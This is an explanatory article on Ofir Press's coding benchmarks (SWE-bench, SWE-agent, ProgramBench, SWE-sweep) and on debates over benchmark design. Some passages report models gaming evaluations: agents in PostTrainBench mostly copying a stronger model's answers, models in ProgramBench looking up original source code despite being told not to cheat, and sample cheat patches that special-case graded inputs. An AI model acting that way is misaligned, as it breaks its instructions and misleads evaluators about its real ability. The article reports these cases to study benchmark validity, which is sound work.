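# Ofir Press on measuring AI coding agents and designing hard benchmarks

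## Who Ofir Press is and how SWE-bench works

Ofir Press is a computer scientist who builds tests for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and programming assistants. He and colleagues at Princeton University created SWE-bench, which measures whether an AI system can fix real software bugs, and SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model attempt such fixes. SWE-bench is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. Its users include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Press's website, where he describes his work as pushing "the frontier of AI capabilities" through new benchmarks.

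Press studied at Tel Aviv University and took his doctorate at the University of Washington under Noah Smith, during which he spent two years as a visiting researcher at Facebook's AI lab. He then joined Karthik Narasimhan's group at Princeton as a postdoctoral researcher, and SWE-bench and SWE-agent both date from that time. He probably now works at Meta FAIR, one of Meta's AI research labs. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) lists him there, and his own site describes the postdoc in the past tense, although a profile on a conference website, *Ofir Press*, still lists him at Princeton.

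### Before SWE-bench

Press began publishing on language models in 2016, and for about six years he looked for ways to improve them without making them larger or slower. His first widely adopted method was weight tying. A language model uses one large table of numbers to convert each incoming word into a vector (a list of numbers), and another to convert the network's final vector into a score for every possible next word. In *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, Press and Wolf (2016) used one table for both, which shrank one model from 66 million parameters to 51 million and improved its predictions on unseen text. GPT-2 and BERT later used weight tying too, but *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that separate tables are now more common in models with several billion parameters.

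His second well-known method, ALiBi ("attention with linear biases"), lets a model handle longer text than it was trained on. Attention is the step in which a model scores each earlier word for its relevance to the current one. In *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), Press, Smith and Lewis subtracted a penalty from each score, proportional to the distance between the two words, and dropped the usual position markers. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on passages of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), predicted passages of 2,048 tokens as well as a conventional model trained at that length, and it trained 11% faster.

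The last paper of his doctorate matters more for what came later, because in it he and his co-authors paired a measurement with a method. The measurement is the compositionality gap. Suppose a model knows that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, and also knows that Boyne was born in 1971. Ask it straight out for the birth year of the book's author and it may still get the answer wrong. To compute the gap, take all the questions whose two halves the model answers correctly, and count the fraction it gets wrong when the question comes in one piece:

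gap = 1 − (questions with both halves and the whole right) ÷ (questions with both halves right)

Press and his co-authors found such a gap across the GPT-3 family of models, using questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. To address it, they proposed self-ask, a prompt that makes the model write and answer sub-questions before giving its final answer. Because the sub-questions appear as separate text, a search engine can answer them instead of the model, and Press reports that this improved results further.

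The gap has since narrowed but has not closed. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used a terser question format and found a gap of 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model they tested and 39% in the largest. The gap was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, and 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that does not. This is roughly what one would expect from self-ask, although o4-mini is proprietary and Khandelwal and Pavlick are wary of naming a cause.

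### From bug report to task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where software projects keep their code. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an "issue" describing it. A developer who has written a fix submits it as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they accept it. Careful developers also include automated tests to show that the fix works. The issue can then serve as the task and the tests can be used to check a solution, so nobody has to write either from scratch.

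In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib. They kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, its text mentioned an issue it resolved (a phrase such as "fixes #24" was enough), and it changed at least one test file. That left 11,407 candidates.

Next, the team filtered the candidates by running their code. For each one, it rebuilt the project as it stood just before the fix, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the human fix and ran them again. At least one test had to fail the first time and pass the second. The team threw out candidates that would not install or run, and those whose tests called a function or class that the fix had introduced, since nobody could guess the name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in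 forty of the original pull requests. Django supplies 850 of them, and Django and the algebra system SymPy together make up more than half.

For each task, the AI system receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase from before the fix. Issues average 195 words and codebases average 438,000 lines. The typical human fix changes about 15 lines, so finding the right place to edit is much of the difficulty. The system answers with a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.

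Two groups of tests then grade the patch:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check whether the problem in the issue has gone away.
- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after. They check that the patch has not broken something else.

These are hidden tests, which are automatic checks of the code that the system does not see while it works. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, so most tasks use only one test to check whether the bug is gone.

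One of the tasks, sphinx-8713, shows the whole procedure. Sphinx is a program that generates documentation from code. A user reported that it misformatted a section titled "Other Parameters" when the setting `napoleon_use_param` was on. The issue included sample code to reproduce the fault and a pointer to the suspect lines. Jimenez and colleagues gave the task to SWE-Llama, an open model they had trained for the purpose, along with the full contents of the files that the human fix had changed, 1,558 lines of input in all. The model found the right function but edited it as though the setting were always on, whereas the human developer had made the code check the setting first. One of the tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares the result with the expected text. The model's version failed that test, so the task was marked "not resolved". The patch may well have helped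 the user who reported the bug while changing the output for people who had left the setting off, which a reader skimming the patch could easily miss.

### SWE-bench Verified

The hidden tests can be unfair because they come from the original pull requests. A developer writes tests for a fix they have just made, and has no reason to consider whether someone who has seen only the issue could pass them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a bad case from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. In the issue, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` option and asks whether they have missed something. To pass the tests, a patch must make the function raise a deprecation warning in the exact wording that the developers later chose in a discussion. The AI system never sees that discussion, and an excellent programmer given the same information would fail too.

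OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to help track risky capabilities, so it hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings and removed any task that scored a 2 or 3 on either measure. This deliberately strict rule removed 68.3% of the sample. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, including some tasks flagged for both.

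OpenAI and the SWE-bench team chose 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, with the best openly available software around it, resolved 33.2% of them, against 16% on the original benchmark. Part of that jump could reflect easier tasks, since reviewers judged that fewer than a tenth of the Verified tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. But OpenAI also compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty and found that scores rose within each band. This suggests that removing nearly impossible tasks also raised the scores, which means the original SWE-bench had understated what models could do.

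Verified became the version that AI companies usually quoted. OpenAI itself stopped using it in February 2026, after top scores had climbed far above the 2024 figures. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and contamination (the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data).

### The program around the model

When SWE-bench came out in October 2023, the best score of any tested system was 1.96%, from Anthropic's Claude 2. The models could not open files, run code or try a second time. A keyword search picked out files that looked relevant to the issue, and the model had to write its patch from those alone. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, the search found none of the files that needed changing in almost half the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, its resolve rate rose only to 4.8%, so the low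 score reflected the limits of both the set-up and the model.

SWE-agent, which appeared in May 2024, turned the model into a coding agent, a language model that works on software in a loop, running commands and reading their output. The program that runs the loop and gives the model tools and instructions is called the scaffold. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that a language model is a new kind of computer user and needs an interface designed for it, just as human programmers work better in a code editor than at a bare command line. A person can skim past irrelevant output, but a model has to process all of it, which takes more computation and can make its answers worse.

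They therefore built a small set of commands suited to the model. A search returns at most 50 results, and if there are more, the agent gets a message suggesting a narrower query. The file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. A single command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. If the edit would introduce a syntax error, the scaffold rejects it and shows the reason. The scaffold also shortens each older output to one line so that stale text doesn't fill the model's limited working space.

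To measure how much the special commands helped, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo with and without them on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 simpler tasks from the benchmark. Some runs began with a worked example of how to solve a task.

| GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, 2024 | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Keyword search, one attempt, no commands | 2.7% |
| Plain Linux shell, no demonstration | 7.3% |
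| Plain Linux shell, with demonstration | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent, no demonstration | 16.3% |
| SWE-agent, with demonstration | 18.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 10.7 percentage points compares SWE-agent with a demonstration to the shell without one. When both had a demonstration, the gain was 7 points, or 21 more tasks out of 300, and when neither did, it was 9 points. The design of the interface also mattered. When the team added a search tool that stepped through results one at a time, as a human's code editor does, the agent resolved 12.0% of tasks, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search tool. It tended to go through every result until it had used up its budget. On the full benchmark, SWE-agent resolved 12.47% of tasks, more than three times the previous best of 3.8%.

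This success made scores harder to interpret. Other groups built their own scaffolds, and by August 2024 GPT-4's results on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold, as OpenAI noted when it introduced Verified. A leaderboard that mixes scaffolds can show which complete system does best, but it is much less useful for judging which model is better, which was the team's original question according to the SWE-bench website.

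In July 2025 the team released mini-SWE-agent, which is almost the opposite extreme. Its core is about 100 lines of code, and the model works only through bash, the ordinary Linux command line, without special commands for searching, viewing or editing files. The agent adds each command and its output to the end of a single record, which the model reads in full at every step. The developers write in the project's description, *Nano SWE Agent*, that models had since become more capable and that much of the 2024 machinery "is not needed at all to build a useful agent". Their main evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 74% on Verified with bash alone. That is good evidence that a plain shell is now enough for strong results, but weaker evidence that a special interface adds nothing, since the description includes no rerun of the 2024 comparison with a newer model.

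The minimal scaffold is useful for comparing models because it gives them all the same tools, and little in those tools could suit one company's model better than another's. Yang, Lieret and colleagues said they used it in ProgramBench to avoid mistaking differences between scaffolds for differences between models. But a model that works best with its own maker's tools may look weaker in a bare shell than it would to a customer using those tools. The scaffold has also changed over time. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's written text, while version 2 has the model issue them through a built-in function for calling tools, and the SWE-bench team warns that scores from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

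## His rules for a good benchmark, and an objection to them

Press gave his advice on designing benchmarks in a blog post, *How to Build Good Language Modeling Benchmarks*. Other researchers quote the part about difficulty, where he says that even the best systems should do very badly on a benchmark when it comes out. His standards for tasks and grading are clearest from SWE-bench itself and from what he and his co-authors have said about it.

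### Real tasks, graded automatically

The tasks in SWE-bench are work that somebody wanted done. In Forward Future's *Revolutionizing Programming with SWE-bench and SWE-agent*, an interview with Press, Kilian Lieret and Carlos Jimenez, Jimenez describes it as a test of fixing software "in real-world settings". Jason Wei gives a practical reason for choosing tasks like this in *Successful language model evals*. One of several benchmarks Wei has built included recommending films and closing brackets correctly. Larger models did better on these tasks, but nobody could conclude much from a good score, and he thinks researchers don't care deeply about a benchmark like that.

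Real bug reports still cover only a small part of a programmer's job. Chen points out in *State of Benchmarks* that SWE-bench Verified mostly tests well-specified fixes to mature Python code, and people could solve 194 of its 500 problems in under 15 minutes. It does little to measure how well agents make design decisions or solve problems where tests cannot establish whether the answer is right.

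SWE-bench's grading is automatic and produces a single number, the resolve rate. Wei can't think of a great benchmark without a single-number score. He also wants the grading to be "extremely correct", because a researcher who finds that a model was marked down unfairly may give up on the whole benchmark. SWE-bench does worse on correctness, since developers wrote its hidden tests to check their own fixes. Even the human-screened Verified set contains xarray-6992, a task whose issue describes one isolated problem, though the official fix addresses five and is more than 150 lines long. Chen found that none of the more than 100 public submissions had solved it.

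### A launch score near zero

The launch score is the best score any tested system reaches when a benchmark is released. Press tells designers to aim for benchmarks on which systems would score "-200% at launch". He means questions so hard that, in the words Chen quotes, "even if the models improve 3x they'll still get zero".

The argument for this is that a benchmark stops being useful once models do well on it. Wei recalls that models mastered GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older language tests, so quickly that researchers could no longer show large gains on them and stopped using them. Andy Konwinski (2024), in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, adds that a low score helps people direct their effort to the right place. He wants benchmarks to work like unit tests, which are small checks on pieces of code that fail until the code does what it should. SWE-bench is one of his favourites because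 it tests something AI systems could not yet do at a human level.

SWE-bench's launch score of 1.96% came close to Press's standard but didn't quite meet it. The team's original goal for SWE-agent was to triple that score to about 6%, and SWE-agent reached twice that goal within seven months.

A very low score can also discourage people from trying a benchmark, as Press told Forward Future: "People were afraid to even attempt it." Interest picked up after SWE-agent showed that progress was possible. A benchmark on which every system scores zero also can't rank them, a risk Press has since accepted with ProgramBench, which launched at 0%. Bas Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, instead recommends aiming for a "frontier difficulty band", which suggests that tasks can be too hard as well as too easy.

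A low launch score can also partly reflect how little work has gone into the set-up around the model. SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench Lite more than sixfold without changing the model or the tasks.

### Goel's objection

In *What does your benchmark actually measure?* (2026), Shashwat Goel, a researcher who blogs as shash42, argues that designers who aim for a low score at launch are minimising the wrong thing. Once a benchmark matters, developers will train models on similar tasks, tune prompts and build special scaffolds to raise their scores. They will find the easiest way to do it, and Goel thinks the benchmark measures whatever that way requires. He thinks designers should instead minimise the score a system can reach after developers have made these efforts.

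His main concern is shortcuts, which are ways to raise a score without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Multiple-choice tests are a simple example. Test writers often invent the wrong answers, and the right one can stand out. Goel and his colleagues trained a simple classifier on the answer choices alone to estimate how many items in popular tests a system could get right this way. He also reports that a system can answer at least half of MMMU Pro, a test of understanding images and text together, without seeing the images.

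A newer case is PostTrainBench, which people treat as a measure of whether AI can automate AI research. An agent gets ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small language model. These limits rule out most training methods, so the most promising approach is to find worked answers from a stronger model online and train the small one to imitate them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, the two best models on the benchmark when Goel wrote, did this in most runs. A lab trying to improve the world's strongest model could not use this approach, because it would have no stronger model to copy.

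To catch such problems before release, Goel suggests that designers imagine training a model on many tasks like those in the benchmark until it scores 90%, then ask what it still could not do. For SWE-bench, the answer would include most of the work Chen lists as missing. Designers can also attack their own benchmark by training small models on it or asking a coding agent to look for exploits. Goel had OpenAI's Codex look for exploits in an unfinished project, and the results led his team to rethink the whole evaluation.

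Taken literally, though, "minimise the score under optimisation" has the same flaw as "minimise the launch score", because an impossible benchmark would best satisfy both. A designer should instead minimise the score a system can reach without the intended ability. UIUC Kang Lab, a university research group, calls a task valid when an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the target capability. A shortcut violates the "only if" condition, and an unfair hidden test violates the "if" condition. By that standard, SWE-agent's gain on SWE-bench Lite was legitimate because better tools helped the model find and edit the right code, which is part of fixing a bug.

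### What happens when designers keep only the failures

Goel also objects to discarding candidate tasks that a strong model solves, a practice encouraged by the pursuit of low launch scores. If a team collects 1,000 candidates and the model solves 700, the team publishes the other 300. The model's launch score is then 0%, because it has already failed all of them.

Now suppose those failures were due to chance, and every attempt at every task independently had a 70% chance of success. The 300 published tasks would then be no harder than the 700 discarded ones. A new model of the same ability should solve 0.7 × 300 = 210 of the published tasks, or 70%, and so should the old model if it tried again. The score would rise from 0% to 70% without any progress in AI.

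Goel readily admits that real failures are not independent. Some tasks are harder than others for any current model, and models built in similar ways tend to struggle with the same things. The size of the effect depends on how much the tasks differ. If *p* is the chance that a model of this ability solves a given task, a comparable model's expected score on the published tasks is:

expected score = average of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ average of (1 − *p*)

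Both averages are over all the candidates. In each row below, the first model is expected to solve 700 of the 1,000, so its launch score on the 300 failures is always 0%.

| Chance of solving each of the 1,000 candidates | Comparable model's expected score on the 300 failures |
|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 70% |
| 90% on 600 tasks, 40% on 400 | 50% |
| 100% on 600 tasks, 25% on 400 | 25% |
| 100% on 700 tasks, 0% on 300 | 0% |

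The launch score accurately predicts how a comparable model would do only in the last row. Real benchmarks probably fall somewhere in the middle. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, each model attempted every task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five attempts for only 9. If a team had run the model once and kept the tasks it failed, which of the other 38 tasks they kept would have depended partly on luck.

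Different models also fail on different tasks. The task scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the two leaders on ExpertCrowd-SWE, had a correlation of only 0.42 and differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks. The team had selected the tasks for difficulty, which can weaken a correlation, so the correlation might well be higher in an unfiltered set. Still, a benchmark made from one model's failures is likely to make rival models look better by comparison.

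Filtering by failure also concentrates broken tasks, which pushes scores the other way. According to Chen, the research group Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks have errors. Suppose 5% of the 1,000 candidates were impossible as written. The model would fail all 50, so the filter would keep them all, and they would make up 17% of the published benchmark. At 10%, they would make up a third of it, and no system could score above 67% without cheating.

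This is why a failure is weak evidence of difficulty until someone has looked at the task. When Epoch AI checked Verified for remaining flaws, it started with the 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, and manually reviewed 40 of them. The problem can be much worse in other benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark in the same style, are broken. In *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, Ivan Bercovich advises designers to read through failed runs to check that the failures reflect the model's limits and not an unfair task.

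### How much of the objection applies to Press

Jimenez and colleagues did not filter out SWE-bench tasks that models had solved, so the 1.96% figure did not result from this kind of selection.

Press's "-200%" also rules out more than it may seem to. In the first row of the table, a comparable model would score 70% on the filtered benchmark, so the benchmark fails his requirement that a model three times better would still get zero. Readers can't see this from the launch score, because a benchmark that met the requirement would also show 0%. A team that filters could check by running the same model again on the tasks it kept and publishing the second score. This takes little extra work and would reveal most of the effect of luck, although it would not find shortcuts or broken tasks.

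Goel and Press disagree less about shortcuts than Goel's headline suggests. Goel says Press's post was "ahead of its time" in telling designers to anticipate them, and he describes the advice in its section "Bonus and other guidelines" as examples of thinking about what happens to a benchmark under optimisation. He complains that readers now overlook that section. He does not object to hard benchmarks either, and notes that removing shortcuts makes a benchmark last longer, which is also the purpose of a low launch score. His remaining objection is mostly about emphasis, which matters because a launch score is easy to measure and advertise, while a shortcut that nobody has exploited yet does not show up in the results.

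### Hard by nature, or hard for current models

A designer can often explain why a task is hard before running any model on it. Epoch AI built a benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems from mathematical questions that people have tried and failed to answer, but whose solutions a program can check. SWE-bench is hard because a model has to find the right few lines in a very large codebase. When a team keeps a task only because today's models failed it, there may be no such explanation. Goel advises working out what makes the retained tasks harder than the discarded ones, because later gains may come from models improving only at that.

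Tasks that are hard for models are not always hard for people. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, launched in 2026, leading models scored below 1%, although people could solve every task to some degree, according to AI Engineer, a conference organiser. A score of zero also does not always last. A GPT model solved a first ProgramBench task the week after ProgramBench's launch, according to an interview with John Yang, one of the benchmark's creators, by the company Snorkel AI.

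ExpertCrowd-SWE combines the two approaches. Vrdoljak and colleagues asked experienced engineers to write new change requests for codebases they knew, and required the difficulty to come from reasoning. Engineers could make a task depend on several parts of the program, or on an unwritten convention that a careful reader of the code could discover, but they couldn't withhold a necessary fact. The team then selected the final 100 tasks "for difficulty against current frontier models" but didn't give a cut-off, so it's hard to say how much the selection lowered the scores.

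The team did guard against some of the problems with filtering. The author's own solution had to score 100% on every task. This rules out impossible tasks, but not vague requests or graders that reject other good answers. For 35 tasks, the grader also had to accept a different valid solution. For 30, it had to reject a deliberate cheat, such as a patch that recognised the graded inputs and treated them specially. Those cheats are a small version of the attack that Goel recommends.

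Even after selection, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% at launch, far above what Press recommends. But ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit, and only 26.6% of that model's runs earned full marks. Four of the other models scored between 32% and 40% with partial credit, and would have scored between 1% and 4% without it. SWE-bench gives no partial credit. A designer can therefore get a much lower launch score from the same tasks by grading more strictly.

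## How his newer benchmarks were made harder

An agent working on SWE-bench starts with a written bug report and a codebase that mostly works. The benchmarks that Press and his collaborators have released since 2025 remove the bug report or the code, or replace the pass mark with a score that has no fixed maximum.

| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | What raises its score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (2023) | A codebase and a bug report | Fixing the reported bug |
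| AlgoTune (2025) | A working numerical program | Making it run faster |
| CodeClash (November 2025) | A goal | Beating other agents |
| ProgramBench (May 2026) | A compiled program and its documentation | Writing new code that behaves the same way |
| SWE-sweep (October 2026) | A codebase | Fixing bugs that nobody has pointed out |

### ProgramBench

In ProgramBench, the agent has no code to start from. It receives the user documentation and an executable, a compiled program that a computer can run but a person can't easily read. It has to write source code and a build script that produce a program with the same behaviour. It can use any programming language and organise the code in any way.

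Yang and colleagues made the 200 tasks from open-source projects. The projects range from small command-line tools to major software such as the database SQLite, the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The median project has 8,635 lines of code and the largest has 2.7 million. The team removed the source code and tests, switched off internet access, and set the executable's permissions so that the agent can run it but can't inspect its contents. The agent therefore has to learn what the program does by trying it. For example, if the documentation lists an option, the agent can run the program with that option on several inputs and see the output.

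To compare behaviour, the team needed tests that would work on a rewrite in any language and with any structure. A separate agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, explored each original program and wrote the tests. Each test runs a command and checks its visible results, such as printed text or new files. The agent could read the original source code, so it tracked which lines its tests had run and wrote more tests to reach the rest. The team threw out any test that the original program did not pass every time, and any that a dummy program could pass. That left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task, far more than in SWE-bench.

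This method removes much of the unfairness that OpenAI found in SWE-bench's tests, because an agent that needs the exact wording of a warning can run the original program and read it. Yang and colleagues also audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the documentation.

Tests that miss faults are harder to rule out. The generated tests for the PHP interpreter run 61.6% of its lines, close to the 64.6% that the PHP developers' own tests run. A rebuilt interpreter could count as solved and still go wrong in the parts that no test exercises.

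Nine models attempted the tasks with mini-SWE-agent, with up to six hours and 1,000 steps for each task. None fully solved any of them, though the 0% score lasted only about a week. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks, or six programs. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level on 2.5% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, never reached it.

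Part of the difficulty comes from having to pass every test. Suppose a rebuilt program had a 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all of them would be 0.99^770, or about 0.04%. At 99.9% per test, the chance would be 46%. The odds are better in practice because failures cluster, with one faulty function often able to fail many tests at once. Still, a fairly small improvement in the programs could produce a very large jump in the resolve rate. The share of tests passed would rise more smoothly, but Yang and colleagues recommend using it only to compare models, since a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw.

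Some models also stopped very early. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls and $0.33 per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 calls and $27.09, while Claude Opus 4.7 did better than both with 93 calls and $3.81. Working longer doesn't guarantee a better program, but a prompt or scaffold that made GPT-5.4 work longer might well have raised its score.

The same programs tended to be hard for all the models. They did better on small tools such as the search utility fzf, and much worse on FFmpeg and PHP. This suggests that the difficulty comes mostly from the programs themselves, which is reassuring given Goel's worry about benchmarks built from one model's failures.

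Models could cheat on open-source programs by copying the original code. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving four models internet access while telling them not to cheat. Nine AI judges then read the record of each run. A majority of the judges flagged cheating on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40–57% of these models' tasks, so the team blocked internet access rather than rely on detecting cheating.

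A model may also remember the code from its training. To make memorised code less useful, the team ran a version in which the agent had to use a different programming language from the original. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and stayed about the same for the rest. Memory may have helped the two Opus models, but they could also have done worse because the new language suited the task less well.

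A separate experiment shows that this kind of task can quickly become easy. In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu asked agents to write Zstd, a compression tool that is also a ProgramBench task, from its public specification. GPT-5.6 Sol passed every hidden test in about 63% of runs at medium effort. GPT-6 Astra did so in over 99%, at less than a third of the cost. Luu then tried Pandoc, a much harder document converter, and no set-up passed all the tests even after about 14 rounds of work. These agents had a full written specification and no executable to imitate, so the results don't translate directly into ProgramBench scores.

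### SWE-sweep

SWE-sweep removes the bug report. The agent has to find and fix bugs in a whole repository, with no error message or hint about where to look. The aim is to test whether AI can catch bugs before users report them, according to *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布* (杨, 2026), a news report on the Chinese site DoNews. The researchers who built the benchmark work at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, Harvard, Stanford and other institutions.

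The benchmark contains about 4,100 past bugs from 100 real open-source repositories. For each repository, the team picked a version of the code that contained many of these bugs at once. It kept only bugs that an agent could discover by reading the repository. The correct behaviour had to follow from something already there, such as a comment, a unit test or a statement of what a function should return. For example, a bug would qualify if a function returned an unsorted list when its comment specified a sorted one. A bug that was discovered only through a customer's unusual set-up probably would not.

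Each bug has its own hidden test, which must go from failing to passing. The repository's existing tests must also pass, and if the agent's changes break any of them, it scores zero for that run, however many bugs it has fixed. SWE-bench has a similar check, but each of its tasks has only one bug, so an agent that breaks something loses credit for only one fix.

This rule can make it sensible to stop early. Suppose every edit fixes a listed bug but has a probability *r* of breaking an existing test. After *k* edits, the expected score is:

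expected bugs fixed = *k*(1 − *r*)^*k*

This peaks at about *k* = 1/*r*. With a 5% risk per edit, an agent should stop after about 20 edits, because each further edit would be expected to lose more than it gains. Attempting all 41 bugs is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 2.4%. An agent can reduce the risk by running the existing tests as it goes, as a good programmer would.

In the first results, GPT-6 Astra did best, fixing 9.5% of the bugs at an average cost of $32.50 per repository. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 4.7% at $72.30, and GPT-5.6 Luna third with 2.5%. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was ninth with 0.6%, and most of the others fixed less than 1%. On average, Astra cost about $8 per listed bug fixed and Sol about $38. The Astra result was probably added late, because 杨's summary gives 4.7% as the best score and the article later lists Astra among models still to be added.

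More computing effort usually led to more fixes, but with diminishing returns, and later edits sometimes broke earlier fixes. All the ranked models used the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The researchers also tried others, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found no clear advantage.

### Real bugs that earn no credit

An agent gets no credit on SWE-sweep for fixing a real bug that isn't on the list. How much this matters depends on how many such bugs agents find. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), an independent study from the same month, provides some evidence on this.

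They took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. They then collected 2,457 bugs that were already present and that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents had to report bugs but did not have to repair them, and a language model checked each report against the list. Two numbers summarise the results:

- Recall is the share of the listed bugs that the agent found.
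- Precision is the share of the agent's reports that matched a listed bug.

GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort had the highest recall, 20.8%. Its precision was 6.7%, and no model exceeded 8.1%. Precision counts every unmatched report as a false alarm, but when Paina and colleagues had a panel of AI judges investigate a sample of these reports, the panel confirmed 84% of them as real bugs. The researchers also graded 180 reports by hand without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with it on 93% of the reports where both reached a conclusion.

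The number of uncounted bugs could be very large. Sol's best run produced 8,285 reports, of which about 550 matched the list. If 84% of the rest were real, Sol found roughly 6,500 more bugs in that run, before removing any duplicates. Astra's 9.5% on SWE-sweep is also a share of one list, so it doesn't show how many real bugs Astra fixed in total.

One reasonable argument for ignoring the extra bugs is that maintainers may not care about them. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs reported by agents would remain unfixed for at least ten years. The bugs agents report also differ in kind from the ones maintainers fix. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons make up 19% of agents' reports but 10% of maintainers' fixes, while code that fails to handle one supported type of input makes up 8% of reports and 18% of fixes. The researchers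 argue that if maintainers were only short of time, the bugs they left would resemble the ones they fixed, so their choice of which bugs to fix must reflect their priorities.

This argument seems hasty, because maintainers can only fix bugs that somebody has noticed. People often notice bugs while using the software, whereas the agents in the study mostly read code. Bugs that appear only in a specific environment make up 10.8% of maintainers' fixes and 4.7% of agents' reports. Bugs that require looking at the program's visual output make up 3.8% of the fixes and 0.7% of the reports. A wrong comparison deep in the code may not have affected anyone yet, but it could still be serious when it does. The list therefore reflects both how much a bug matters and how easily people come across it.

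SWE-sweep's selection rule should reduce this mismatch, since it leaves out bugs that nobody could find from the repository alone. But the list is still incomplete, and the penalty for breaking tests makes the missing bugs matter more, because a correct fix for an unlisted bug adds nothing to the score and carries some risk of losing all of it. Training a model to do well on SWE-sweep might therefore teach it to guess which bugs maintainers had fixed and leave the others alone. Goel raises this kind of problem when he asks what a benchmark measures once people optimise for it.

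One alternative is to give separate credit for unlisted bugs. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) do this with the Active-SWE benchmark in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports*. The model fixes whatever bugs it finds and writes tests to demonstrate them, which must fail on the old code and pass on the new code. An AI judge checks that every claimed bug has such a test. This is a useful second score, but it depends heavily on the judge, because almost any change in behaviour, even an unwanted one, can produce a test that fails before it and passes after it. Active-SWE also specifies which files to inspect, so it doesn't test the whole-repository search that makes SWE-sweep hard.

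That search seems to depend heavily on how the work is organised. When Paina and colleagues asked an agent to audit a whole repository in one session, GPT-5.6 Luna found 0.9% of the listed bugs and Claude Sonnet 5 found 0.6%. When they split each repository into small groups of files, gave each group its own session, and supplied extra context about the project, those figures rose to 7.6% and 7.9%. SWE-sweep's finding that other scaffolds gave no clear advantage may therefore apply only to general-purpose ones. A scaffold that divided up the repository could plausibly raise the scores a lot without any change to the models, although it would have to keep the separate fixes from interfering with each other.

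Agents do much better when the search is narrower. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, they have to find and fix one known bug in a web application, and the best result is 59.0%. Recognising a failure is often the hard part. On one task, all four agents the researchers examined saw the application go wrong, but only two treated it as a bug. Fixes to other real bugs earn no credit here either.

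### Scores without a fixed maximum

If models keep improving, all the benchmarks above will eventually saturate, with top scores too high to separate the best systems. AlgoTune and CodeClash can't saturate in this way because their scores aren't based on how many tasks an agent solves.

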